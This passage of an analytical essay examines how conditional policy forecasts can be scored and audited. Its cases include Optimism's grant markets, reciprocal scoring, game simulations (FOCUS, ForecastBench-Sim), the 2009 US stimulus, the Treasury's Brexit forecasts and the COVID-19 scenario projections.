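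The predicted levels seem to have been badly wrong. In the discussion of Optimism's *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, a critic wrote that the markets had predicted a gain of about $250 million, when the actual gain was about $30 million. The critic added that most of the change came from movements in token prices, not new deposits. Another participant had already complained on Optimism's forum that the falling price of OP was disturbing the experiment. The critic had an interest in the comparison because they were preparing a charter and budget for the next season, but an eightfold error is hard to dismiss. Even halving the forecast, as Vivalt advises for treatment effects, would have left it at about four times the actual gain.

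The question was also a poor guide to where grants would do the most good, because it had no baseline for how much a project would grow without one. A project that was about to grow anyway would score well but have little need of the money. Optimism later compared projects on either side of the cutoff to see whether the grants had caused the growth, but so few projects were close to the cutoff that the comparison is unlikely to show whether they did.

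The forecasters' rewards were small and probably encouraged gambling. Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* lists prizes of 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000 OP for the top three, and 4,000 OP shared among 4th to 30th place. A forecaster far down the rankings had nothing to lose from a wild bet. Anyone connected with an applicant also had an interest in a 100,000 OP grant, over thirty times the top forecasting prize. That was a much stronger temptation than the one facing Boutilier's forecaster with a relative in the banquet business.

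Other organisations use real money, which makes careless bets more expensive. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* reports that MetaDAO, which runs decision markets on the Solana blockchain, has signed up at least a dozen teams. Goverland reproduces a proposal for GnosisDAO to join Kleros and Velora in trying futarchy. These examples show that people are willing to try the method, but they don't show that it leads to better decisions.

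The choice of outcome makes the results of Velora's markets even harder to interpret. Velora's *PIP-72* says that token price is the only core measure its markets can use for now. Token prices react to news across the whole cryptocurrency market, which can easily hide the effect of one proposal. One of Velora's sample questions asks what the token's price will be if monthly trading volume passes a certain level. Velora can't simply choose its trading volume, so the answer is an observational conditional.

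A grants programme would be a good place to try the weighted scores that Chen and colleagues recommend, because a bad grant does far less harm than a bad national policy. Optimism, whose markets had 23 candidates, could have funded the five with the highest forecasts and given a sixth grant by lottery to one of the other 18. Each of those 18 would have had a one in 18 chance, so the organisers would have multiplied the scores for the winner by 18. Forecasters who talked down a good project would then have risked a bad score, because the project could still have won the lottery. To score forecasts of growth without a grant, Optimism would also have had to give each of the five favourites a small chance of getting nothing.

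## Scoring by other forecasters' answers and in simulated worlds

A ministry that won't choose between plans at random will never see a result for the plan it rejects. It can instead score its advisers against the answers of other good forecasters, or against a computer simulation in which researchers can rerun history under a different policy.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring, in which the organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and divides them into two teams that don't communicate. Each forecaster answers the policy question and earns more the closer her answer is to the other team's median. If that median is 40%, a forecaster who says 45% has a squared error of 0.0025, and one who says 60% has an error of 0.04. The organiser can pay everyone as soon as the forecasts are in. Forecasts for both plans are scored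 whichever one the ministry adopts, so forecasters can't improve their scores by influencing the choice.

The method should produce honest answers if each forecaster expects the others to look for the truth. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three people who estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three agree. They could settle on zero, because anyone who alone changed her answer would lose the prize. But if two of them know that the third, Anna, always does the modelling, and that anyone who does it will reach 500 million, they can win only by giving that answer too. The organiser therefore needs at least one forecaster whom the others trust to make an honest effort, and a prize large enough to make the effort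 worthwhile.

A more general model gives each forecaster a noisy estimate of the truth, *θ*, which becomes more precise as she does more research. If she reports *f* and the average report is *m*, her satisfaction is

−*α*(*f* − *θ*)² − *π*(*f* − *m*)² − the cost of her research,

where *α* is how much she cares about the truth and *π* is the size of the prize. Her best report is a weighted average:

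*f* = (*α* × her estimate of *θ* + *π* × her estimate of *m*)/(*α* + *π*).

If everyone's research is unbiased, a forecaster has no reason to expect the others' answers to be higher or lower than hers. Her prediction of their answers then matches her own estimate, so she reports what she believes. A larger prize makes more research worthwhile.

Caring about the truth matters here even if *α* is tiny. If *α* were zero, all the forecasters could add ten points to every answer and none would gain by stopping. With any positive *α*, each would move her answer slightly back towards the truth, and they would keep adjusting to one another's answers until the ten points were gone.

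The formula also shows when an adviser will misreport her estimate. Suppose she thinks that closing schools would save 30,000 lives but expects the other team's median to be 10,000. If she cares equally about the truth and the prize, she will report 20,000. If the organiser triples the prize, she will report 15,000. A larger prize can therefore lead advisers to conform more as well as do more research.

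Karger and colleagues would guard against this by choosing forecasters with such good records that nobody expects the others to be biased. They would use large teams so that forecasters don't hold back information for fear that the other team lacks it. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the team will miss it only 0.5% of the time. Their own policy study used teams of about 12, which would miss it 28% of the time. Even if one member finds the article, the team's median may not move. They also suggest keeping team membership anonymous, so that friends on opposite teams can't agree on answers, and giving prizes for well-reasoned explanations to discourage laziness.

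### A test on questions with answers

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions that would resolve on the last day of the month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases in India, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly assigned the 1,284 online participants in the main analysis to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy under Brier scoring, and another competed for $100 prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. The third group's prizes were awarded by lottery. Another 17 superforecasters answered the same questions.

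| Group | Median error, best estimate | Median error, full range | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery (433 people) | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Brier scoring (423) | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring (428) | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters (17) | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

Errors are measured in the lottery group's standard deviations from that group's average error, so zero matches the average and lower is better. The lottery group's own median is below zero because a few terrible forecasts pull up the average. On best estimates, reciprocal scoring did as well as Brier scoring. Participants also gave a low and a high figure, which they thought the result had a 5% and a 95% chance of falling below. When the researchers scored all of these figures together, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group, with about two thirds of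 its improvement over the lottery group.

This is encouraging, but the questions were much easier to research than the effects of a policy. Participants received a link to past data for each question. They also read in the instructions that superforecasters are known to be very accurate, and that the best way to match them was to be accurate. Advisers may trust the other team less when nobody can ever check its answers.

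### Thirteen policies against COVID-19

The second study used the method for its intended purpose. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, first with no sudden change of policy and then under each of 11 policies and two bundles. They had two weeks and worked alone for the first four days. The short-term bundle combined a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order.

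The table shows some of the results. Its median baseline forecast of 285,000 deaths comes from the paper's appendix; the main text gives 280,000.

| Policy | Median forecast of deaths | Reduction from 285,000 | Median forecast of lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term bundle | 236,188 | 48,812 | 48,000 |
| Stay-at-home order | 250,000 | 35,000 | 27,500 |
| Mask mandate | 255,000 | 30,000 | 20,750 |
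| Ban on gatherings over 10 | 261,100 | 23,900 | 22,250 |
| Closing schools | 266,800 | 18,200 | 15,000 |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 270,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| Ban on gatherings over 50 | 273,000 | 12,000 | 7,500 |

The last two columns probably differ because a median of differences need not equal a difference between medians. The mask mandate ranks above the ban on gatherings of more than 10 people in one column and below it in the other. An organiser should decide which calculation to use before seeing the forecasts.

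Asking about bundles showed the researchers how forecasters expected policies to interact, which separate questions could not. By the last column's measure, the three parts of the short-term bundle would save about 65,000 lives if their effects added up, but forecasters expected the bundle to save 48,000. They evidently thought the effects would overlap, since masks do less good when people stay at home.

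The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Their rankings agreed less for the better and worse scenarios, with correlations of 0.60 at the 25th percentile of deaths and 0.74 at the 75th.

### Does agreement mean they were right?

The teams had no contact with each other, but both drew on public sources such as epidemiological models, medical papers and news reports. If their answers agreed only because both tracked the truth, each team's estimates would have a correlation of about 0.91 with the real effects (the square root of 0.83). If both teams had instead relied on the same mistaken model, their correlation with the real effects could be zero. The correlation of 0.83 between the teams is compatible with both explanations. Part of it also follows from logic, because any sensible forecaster will expect a bundle to save at least as many lives as each of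 its parts, and a ban on gatherings over 10 to save at least as many as a ban on gatherings over 50.

The baseline forecasts, which can be checked against reported deaths, were too low. The United States reported just under 379,000 COVID-19 deaths in 2020, compared with the median forecast of 280,000. For 2021 the forecasters expected about 110,000 and gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but the country had recorded almost 317,000 by 29 September. If the other team's median was close to the combined figure, reciprocal scoring would have penalised anyone who correctly forecast the higher death tolls.

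Underestimating deaths probably makes the differences between policies too small, but it doesn't make their ranking wrong. A mask mandate that prevents a tenth of deaths saves 28,000 lives if 280,000 people would otherwise die, and 37,900 if 379,000 would.

Karger and colleagues also compared the ranking with later research. A study of 114 European regions found that restrictions on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, and suggested that strict mask rules did more than closing schools and universities. Other studies found only weak evidence that contact tracing reduced deaths. The forecasters had reached similar conclusions on all three points. However, they ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, while several studies found weak evidence for such orders. Many American orders and recommendations were looser than the one in the question, though. The comparison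 is informal and supports the order of only a few pairs of policies in the ranking. Joshua Monrad, who helped develop reciprocal scoring, was also an author of the European study.

In an anonymous survey after the tournament, 12 of 19 respondents said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, and estimated the difference at 15% on average. For 280,000 deaths, that is 42,000, more than the forecasters expected any single policy to prevent, though Karger and colleagues call the difference minimal. Most of the distortion would cancel out of the estimated policy effect if the seven altered their baseline and policy forecasts alike, but it could hide the effect if they altered only the policy forecasts.

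Their reasons were what one would expect from the model. Seven had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if they thought it might be wrong. Four suspected the other team of bias, and three thought they had information the other team lacked. A forecaster who moves towards her own team's median also makes the team look more united than it is, so the spread of its answers understates its uncertainty.

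Other methods try to reward beliefs that most people don't share. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how common each answer will be. It rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. If the group predicted that 20% of experts would choose plan B and 30% do, those who chose it earn a bonus, even though they are in the minority. Karger and colleagues cite an experiment in which this method made online survey answers more honest. Choice-matching, a related method, ties a person's score partly to the predictions of others who gave the same answer. According to a 2014 analysis, simply rewarding two people for agreeing brings out only what is common knowledge between them. All these methods can encourage people to say what they believe, but they don't correct mistaken beliefs that the experts share.

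### Running history again

Simulations do provide a right answer. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research branch of the American intelligence agencies, had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations in a programme called FOCUS. When an intelligence agency reviews a failure, it asks what would have happened if its analysts had worked differently. According to *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, hardly anyone had measured whether such judgements are accurate, so there was little evidence that agencies were learning the right lessons.

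One was the strategy game Civilization V, in which computer players build rival empires. Quartz's *how individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes a game that the Inca dominated by turn 500. Forecasters read a 57-page report on it and estimated how the Inca would have done if the river around their capital had dried up at the start. The researchers could rerun the game many times with and without the river and measure the average difference.

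Real policies are hard to learn from because each produces only one result, a problem that rerunning a simulation solves. If a plan has a 20% chance of success, 1,000 reruns will estimate that chance with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, which is precise enough to show that a forecast of 40% is wrong. With only one result per plan, showing this would take dozens of similar plans.

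Ezra Karger, who later helped develop reciprocal scoring, took part as a superforecaster. His team could simulate 50 games with six players each, so he first calculated how often different outcomes occurred among those 300 players. His teammate Elaine Rich, a retired pharmacist, first summarised the report in about 200 words. The team then asked experienced players how much a river matters. They also considered whether the drought might help the Inca, because rivals might attack stronger neighbours instead.

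Quartz reports that the superforecasters finished the first round 0.6 standard deviations ahead of a control group of students training as intelligence analysts. Forecasters from the defence contractor Raytheon BBN finished 0.37 standard deviations ahead of the students. The company had recruited them from the public, screened them with intelligence and personality tests, and given them a structured procedure. A third team, from Charles River Analytics, did about as well as the students. The teams differed in whom they recruited and how they worked, so we can't separate the effects of talent and method using these scores.

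The hardest simulation was an epidemic on a fictional island. Forecasters had data from one county and had to predict what closing schools early would have done across the whole island. The superforecasters made the most accurate predictions. They talked to epidemiologists, which Karger and Rich said helped a lot. But the epidemiologists' own forecasts were "way off", according to Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers. The specialists' knowledge seems to have been more useful than their forecasts, as in the laboratory trial with the virologists.

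In *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, part of Raytheon's project, Widmer, Summerville and colleagues tested ways to combine the answers of three-person teams. Each team spent 12 hours analysing 18 counterfactual questions about one of five simulations. Including each member's initial forecast as well as the final one improved the team's error score by 0.0066, the largest gain of any method they tried. Giving more weight to members who were more accurate about factual outcomes made the score worse by 0.0019. Weighting members by their own confidence made almost no difference, and weighting them by their teammates' confidence in them made the score worse by 0.0034. These differences are tiny and may be due to chance, but they give a ministry no reason to assume that the adviser who best understands what happened is also the best judge of counterfactuals.

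### Replaying a saved game

ForecastBench-Sim, which Lee and colleagues released in June 2026, applies the idea to forecasts made in advance. It uses Freeciv, a free game similar to Civilization. Forecasters read a report on a game at turn 60 and predict what will happen between turns 90 and 270. To test interventional forecasts, the researchers have so far altered saved games in two ways, giving a civilisation 500 gold or switching its government to a republic.

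Their main measure of these forecasts is the "intervention gain". A language model first makes a baseline forecast without information about the change, then makes another that assumes it. The gain is positive if the second forecast is closer to the result in the altered game. All nine models in the comparison had positive average gains, from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

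A model can get a positive gain without estimating the effect correctly. Suppose it gives a civilisation a 40% chance of reaching some level of wealth, and 60% if it receives the gold. In the altered game the civilisation reaches that level. If the gain is the fall in the Brier score, it is 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. But the civilisation may also have reached that level in the original game, in which case the gold made no difference to the outcome in this pair of games. The model still gets the full gain for predicting a 20-point effect, because the prediction corrected a baseline that was too low.

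To test the predicted change in probability, the researchers would have to replay both versions many times and compare the prediction with the actual change. Lee and colleagues suggest replaying the same position with different random numbers so they can score a forecast against a frequency instead of a single result.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether the word "if" was enough to change a model's answers. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 for its baseline forecasts and 0.165 when they added a condition that changed nothing. When they told it about the switch to a republic, its score rose to 0.360. They conclude that the model was responding to the content of the intervention and not only to the phrasing. That seems right, but the response made its forecasts much worse, and answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. Opus 4.5 was not one of the nine models with positive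 gains, and they don't explain why its forecasts got worse.

The nine models did poorly even on ordinary forecasts. Their average Brier score was 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead and 0.287 for events 150 turns ahead. The second score is again worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The models answered questions about the report almost perfectly, so misreading it doesn't explain their errors. All nine date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

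The evidence on people is weaker still. In a pilot, ten members of the public answered 24 questions about two games, dividing their probability among five ranges for quantities such as the number of cities. Their average error was 0.171, and combining their forecasts reduced it to 0.154. Spreading the probability evenly over the five ranges would have given a lower error, 0.152. The pilot shows that people can complete the task, but its results can't serve as a human baseline for the models. It tested only ordinary forecasts, so it didn't measure how well people predict the effect of an intervention.

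### From games to policy

A forecaster who does well in these tests can take in a long description, assume one imposed change and follow its consequences through a system with many competing actors. She can't do well by remembering what happened, as people or language models could when tested on past policies. There is also some evidence that the skill carries over to ordinary forecasting. Across 30 language models, performance in Freeciv had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores on a test of real-world forecasting, and 0.63 for the shortest forecasts. But both correlations are for predictions of what will happen, not of what a policy would change.

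The games leave out some features of real policies. In Freeciv, the 500 gold arrives in full on the chosen turn, but a real grant may arrive late or go to the wrong people. The computer players follow fixed rules and can't challenge a policy in court. Karger could start from 50 practice games, while a ministry has no earlier runs of its own country to study. Don Moore, a psychologist who worked with superforecasters but not on FOCUS, told Quartz that he doubted their skills would transfer to every setting. In his research, people who overcame overconfidence in one subject did not necessarily overcome it in another.

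A ministry could reasonably use a simulation to screen out advisers who can't reason about an imposed change at all, but it shouldn't treat the top scorer's forecast of 40% for plan A as more reliable than the forecast of someone with a good record on real programmes.

Simulations may be more useful for comparing methods than for choosing people. Researchers could randomly assign forecasters to consider options together or separately, or to forecast with or without intermediate steps, and measure which group came closer to the true effect. They could test reciprocal scoring the same way. Karger and colleagues first studied it on questions that had known answers but did not involve policies, then on policy questions whose answers could not be checked. In a simulated epidemic, two teams could predict each other's estimates of the effect of closing schools, and the researchers could rerun the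 epidemic a thousand times to see who was right. If they included a misleading article in both teams' background material, they could also measure how often the teams agree on the wrong answer.

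## Checking forecasts against policies that were adopted

To check a forecast after adopting a policy, a ministry needs to find out whether the stated condition held, whether the outcome matched the forecast for that option, and what would have happened under the other option. It can't observe the last of these, so it has to estimate it, using something such as a weighted mix of similar countries that didn't adopt the policy.

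Suppose officials forecast that builders would insulate 90,000 homes under plan A if parliament released the money in March. Parliament releases it in June, and builders insulate 60,000. If the officials have kept their model, they can run it again with a June start. Suppose it now gives 70,000 homes. The miss then splits into two parts:

90,000 − 60,000 = (90,000 − 70,000) + (70,000 − 60,000).

The late money accounts for 20,000 homes, and the other 10,000 are because the officials misjudged how the plan would work. This breakdown doesn't show what plan A achieved. If homeowners would have insulated 50,000 homes without it, the plan added only 10,000.

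### Unemployment under the 2009 stimulus

In January 2009 Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, economic advisers to President-elect Barack Obama, forecast American unemployment with and without a stimulus package of slightly over $775 billion. They expected unemployment to peak at about 9% without the package and just under 8% with it. For the last quarter of 2010 they forecast 8.8% without it and 7.0% with it, a difference of 1.8 percentage points.

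Congress passed a package fairly close in size to the one Romer and Bernstein had assumed in their forecast. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Estimates of Job Creation from the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act* put it at $787 billion. But unemployment reached 10.1% in October 2009 and was still 9.6% the following August (Senate Finance Committee, 2010), higher than Romer and Bernstein had expected without the stimulus.

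Opponents concluded that the stimulus had failed. The House Ways and Means Committee's *As Romer/Bernstein Report Reaches Its First Birthday* (2010) made this case in January, although the forecast of three to four million extra jobs was for the end of that year. The bigger problem is that an unemployment rate of 9.6% at the end of 2010, the same as in August, would have been compatible with very different effects of the stimulus.

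| Effect of the stimulus on unemployment | Rate without the stimulus | Error in the 8.8% baseline forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered it by 1.8 points, as forecast | 11.4% | 2.6 points too low |
| None | 9.6% | 0.8 points too low |
| Raised it by 0.8 points | 8.8% | None |

The baseline forecast could have been right only if the stimulus raised unemployment. The timing also suggests that the baseline was wrong, because unemployment was already above 8% in February 2009, when Obama had only just signed the stimulus into law and hardly any of the money could have had an effect. Other forecasters had made the same mistake. Equitable Growth's *Yes, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein Were Far on the Pessimistic* reproduces a December 2008 forecast by Federal Reserve staff in which unemployment peaked at 8.2%. That forecast probably assumed a stimulus of about $300 billion.

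None of this shows that the stimulus worked. The Joint Economic Committee's *Romer and Bernstein Analysis of Stimulus Effects* (2009) criticized the forecast for giving no useful standard for measuring results. The criticism was fair for the number of jobs saved, because nobody can count people who would otherwise have lost their jobs. The Council of Economic Advisers, which Romer chaired, estimated the effect of the final package with the same method as the original forecast. Multiplying the money by the same factors gives about the same number of jobs whatever happens to unemployment, so it can't test the forecast. A better test would compare places that received a lot of the money with similar places that received less.

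### The Treasury's forecast for a Leave vote

A month before Britain's June 2016 referendum on European Union (EU) membership, the finance ministry, HM Treasury, published *The immediate economic impact of leaving the EU* (2016). It forecast the two years after a vote to leave under two scenarios, a "shock" and a "severe shock". The forecasts in the table are differences from what was expected after a Remain vote, and the last column shows what happened.

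| | Shock | Severe shock | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the pound | −12% | −15% | Fell 13% in a year |
| GDP | −3.6% | −6.0% | Kept growing, with no recession |
| Unemployment | +520,000 | +820,000 | Employment rose |

The National Audit Office's *HM Treasury's economic analysis in the lead-up to the referendum* (2017) lists assumptions that turned out to be wrong. The Treasury had assumed that the government would begin the formal process of leaving the EU immediately, but it waited until March 2017. The Treasury had also assumed that the Bank of England would do nothing, but the Bank cut its interest rate from 0.5% to 0.25%, expanded its bond purchases by £60 billion and offered banks cheap funding to encourage lending.

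The Bank's response probably explains part of the forecast error, though measuring how much would require running the model again. But the Treasury could have expected some response. Leaving it out avoided prejudging the Bank's decision, but meant the forecast described a future that was unlikely from the start. Voters needed to know what would follow from a Leave vote, including how the Bank would respond.

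The Treasury told the National Audit Office that it had been comparing Leave with Remain, not producing a forecast. That is a reasonable defence of the GDP figure, because GDP can grow and still be 3.6% lower than it would have been under Remain. But it doesn't justify the prediction of a recession, which was a claim about the level of growth.

To check the 3.6%, one needs an estimate of growth after a Remain vote. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the government's independent forecaster, provides a simple one. According to Full Fact's *How accurate have Brexit forecasts been since the referendum?*, its last forecast before the referendum was for GDP to grow by about 6.4% between 2015 and 2018. The actual figure was 4.9%. If the OBR would have been right about a Remain vote, the loss was

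1 − 1.049/1.064 = 1.4%.

A study that compared Britain with other countries estimated that the Leave vote had reduced GDP by 1.7% to 2.5% by 2018. By that estimate, the Treasury was right to forecast a loss, but its milder scenario overstated it by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6.

The verdict on a forecast can also depend on when it is audited. The OBR's new forecast in November 2016 was easier to make because the OBR already knew the result of the vote and how the Bank had reacted. The OBR's *Post-referendum forecast judgements* (2018) reports that growth had so far exceeded this forecast by 0.6 percentage points. The OBR later concluded that the forecast had done "remarkably well". Over the whole period to 2018, growth was 4.9%, slightly below the forecast of 5.3%.

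### Reconstructing Britain without Brexit

The most thorough attempt to measure the longer-term cost is *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, 2025). It compares Britain with 33 other countries, weighted in five ways. One is a synthetic control, a mix of countries weighted to resemble Britain as closely as possible before the vote. Bloom and colleagues matched GDP per head from 2006 to early 2016, along with features such as trade and education. They then kept the weights fixed and used the mix's later growth to estimate Britain's growth without Brexit.

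British GDP per head rose by 4% between the referendum and early 2025. Averaged over the five weightings, it ended up 8% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the comparison countries, which implies that their GDP per head rose by about 13% (1.04/1.13 = 0.92).

The result depends on the weights. The United States makes up 61% of the synthetic control and Estonia another 11%, and American growth since 2016 has had causes that Britain might not have shared. Giving more weight to large, nearby economies lowers the estimated loss to 6%, but Brexit may have slowed those economies' growth too, in which case 6% is too low. The highest estimate is 10%.

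As a check, Bloom and colleagues applied the synthetic control method to each other country as if it had voted to leave. Britain's GDP was at the bottom of the resulting range. This makes ordinary variation between countries a less likely explanation, but it can't rule out another shock that affected Britain more than most countries, such as the pandemic.

They therefore also studied about 7,000 British firms and compared those with strong links to the EU with those with few. At a firm with average exposure, employment grew about half a percentage point a year more slowly after the vote than it would have with no exposure. Combining the effects on employment, investment and productivity gives a GDP loss of 6%. Brexit and the pandemic hit different firms, so this method separates their effects better. But it assumes that Brexit had no effect on firms without EU links, which probably makes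 the estimate too low.

Around the time of the Brexit referendum, economists forecast an average long-term loss of about 4% of GDP. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the loss was 4–6% by 2021 and 6–8% by 2025. In a revised abstract, they call the forecasts "relatively accurate" in the short to medium term but too low over a decade. The Treasury's two-year forecast, however, was too pessimistic.

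The Treasury's separate long-term report did better. It forecast a 6.2% loss after 15 years if Britain negotiated a trade agreement with the EU, and 7.5% if it traded without one. Britain negotiated an agreement, so the 6.2% forecast applies. That figure is already within the range of estimated losses after nine years, and will prove too low if the loss keeps growing.

Jessop, in *What the NBER gets wrong on the ‘Economic Impact of Brexit’*, agrees that it would be odd to deny any harm but thinks the reconstruction's 8% estimate is almost entirely wrong. Mould (2026), in *10 years on, how accurate were the Treasury’s worst-case scenarios for Brexit?*, finds that the Treasury's short-term forecasts for inflation and the pound were close, but says the pandemic and later wars make the long-term effect hard to isolate. All five weightings and the study of firms show a loss, but its size is much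 less certain than its direction.

### Wrong assumptions and wrong projections

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which combined the work of several modelling teams, is easier to audit because it wrote down the assumptions behind each round of projections. It published 14 rounds between February 2021 and November 2022, most of them extending several months ahead. A typical round had four scenarios, combining two possibilities for one uncertainty, such as high or low vaccine uptake, with two for another, such as how easily a new variant spreads.

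In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) first checked whether real values fell between those assumed in the scenarios. For example, if the scenarios assumed that 70% or 80% of people would be vaccinated, the real figure had to fall between the two. The assumptions met this test in 14 of the 19 cases that the researchers could check. New variants were a bigger problem. In seven rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not allowed for became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projections.

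To test the projections separately from their assumptions, the researchers dropped all weeks after an unexpected variant had reached 50% of infections. From the remaining weeks they kept only the scenarios closest to what had happened, which left 31% of the original set. The Hub's 95% ranges for weekly cases contained the actual figure only 79% of the time, and the typical individual model's ranges did so only 40% of the time. The projections were therefore overconfident even when their assumptions were roughly right.

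The Delta wave of 2021 shows the difference between the two kinds of error. The scenarios included a realistic range for how easily Delta spread, but the projections still got the timing and size of the wave wrong. Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection faded faster than expected and that people changed their behaviour. Omicron, by contrast, made one round's assumptions so outdated that the Hub never released that round's projections.

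A flawed model can still produce an accurate projection. If the models were sound, the scenarios closest to reality should have produced the best projections. This happened in only 24 of 42 comparisons, so in some of the others the Hub's projection was accurate because errors in the scenario's assumptions offset errors in the models.

The audit didn't check assumptions about restrictions such as limits on gatherings, because the researchers lacked the data. It also didn't test the predicted differences between scenarios, which the researchers say are what matter when deciding whether to intervene. The Hub's comparisons helped American officials decide to recommend booster vaccines for a wide range of ages in 2022, but the Hub's accuracy on weekly cases doesn't show whether it predicted the benefit of boosters correctly. Howerton and colleagues suggest rerunning the models with the conditions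 that occurred, which would at least measure the projection error more cleanly.

### Energy costs and research budgets

Governments that fund energy research want to know how much cheaper a technology will become if they spend more. In surveys, experts often forecast its cost under several research budgets. Only one budget will be adopted, so only one of each expert's forecasts can be checked against the eventual cost.

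Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked forecasts from such surveys and from four kinds of statistical model against actual costs in 2019 (*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*). The models' median forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies, and their ranges were much more likely to contain the actual cost. Almost every forecast by either method underestimated progress. The comparison covers at most ten years, and the researchers warn that six technologies are too few to show that models are generally better (CMCC, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*).

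If experts wrongly forecast a technology's cost under the adopted policy, their estimate of the benefit of more research is also in doubt. Suppose they say that a solar panel will cost €100 under the current research budget and €80 if the government doubles it. The government keeps the current budget and the panel costs €50, so the first forecast was €50 too high. If doubling the budget would have cut the cost by a fifth, as the experts believed, it would have saved €10 per panel rather than €20. But the €50 price is no evidence of whether the true reduction would have been a fifth, a half or nothing.

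A model that extends past cost trends may predict the price of solar panels better than the experts do, but if research spending isn't one of its inputs, the government can't use it to estimate how that spending would affect the price.

Asking experts about something they know better than costs may help. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation has to be customised. Researchers then use past data on similar technologies to estimate how fast costs will fall as production grows. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. This result is promising, but it covers only three technologies and still doesn't measure the effect of a research budget.

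Halving every predicted improvement would be a mistake, because forecasters who are too optimistic about social programmes can evidently be too pessimistic about technology. *Clean technology cost projections* notes that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries. But the forecasts for hydrogen were too optimistic.

### Two presidents and five indicators

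In 2020 Open Philanthropy paid for forecasts of how the United States would fare if Donald Trump won that year's presidential election and if he didn't. *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts*, by a member of its staff, compares the forecasts for 2022 with the results. Each forecaster spread probability over a range of possible values. The second column of the table gives the probability the combined forecast placed at the true value, divided by what an even spread would have placed there. A figure above 1 is better than chance.

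| Indicator | Probability at the true value (even spread = 1) | Gap between candidates, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 share index | 7.4 | 7.5% |
| GDP | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| World Happiness Report rank | 0.5 | 1.6% |
| Share of working-age people with jobs | 0.2 | 0.8% |
| COVID-19 deaths | 0 | 8.8% |

Two of the five forecasts beat chance. The worst was for COVID-19, where forecasters expected 100,000 to 300,000 deaths and there were 750,000. They expected GDP and employment to be almost the same under either president. They may have been right, since presidents have limited control over the economy, or they may have anchored on their first answer. Only one president was in office, so we can't tell from the results which explanation is correct.

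According to the post, a gap between two conditional forecasts means little if it is smaller than the forecasts' usual error. Forecasters expected the US to place 19.9th in the happiness ranking under Trump and 18.4th otherwise, and it came 15th. That error was more than twice the gap. For COVID-19 deaths, the error was about 13 times the gap.

This is a useful warning, but it goes too far if forecasters make the same mistake about both candidates. Suppose their typical error is 3.4 places under either president, and the two errors have correlation *ρ*. The typical error in the gap is then

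3.4 × √(2(1 − *ρ*)).

If forecast errors under the two policies have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error in the predicted gap is 3.4 places, so a predicted gap of 1.5 places is mostly noise. With a correlation of 0.95, the typical error falls to 1.1 places. Forecasters who missed new waves of COVID-19 probably missed them under both presidents, so their estimate of the difference in deaths may have been more accurate than their estimates of deaths under each president. Nobody can check this, because there was no second Trump term beginning in 2021 to compare with the forecasts.

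### If history had gone differently

An audit's result also depends on which of several possible futures happened. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and whose borders would change, up to 25 years ahead. Experts on nuclear proliferation had a better average Brier score on the nuclear questions (0.034) than other forecasters (0.057). Experts on borders had no such advantage on the border questions. The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997.

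The researchers then rescored the same forecasts against hypothetical outcomes. If Iran had built a nuclear weapon, the proliferation experts' advantage would have risen slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43 on a standard measure of effect size. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had then each built one too, the advantage would have fallen to 0.36. So the experts' measured advantage doesn't depend much on whether Iran built a weapon.

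How the proliferation experts compare with the other forecasters depends heavily on whether anyone used a nuclear weapon in combat. In 1997 the experts gave an average chance of 5% that this would happen within ten years and 11% within 25. The others gave 13% and 18%. Since nobody used one, the experts had the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. If someone had used one in the first ten years, the experts' score would have been worse, 0.85 against 0.73.

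Tetlock and colleagues call these changes "counterfactual interventions", but they are not policies, and nobody asked the forecasters in 1997 what would happen if Iran built a bomb. The exercise measures how much of a forecaster's reputation is due to luck. A ministry could do the same with its own advisers. If parliament approved funding for plan A by a single vote, the ministry could ask how it would have judged their forecasts had the vote gone the other way.

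### Which forecasts get audited

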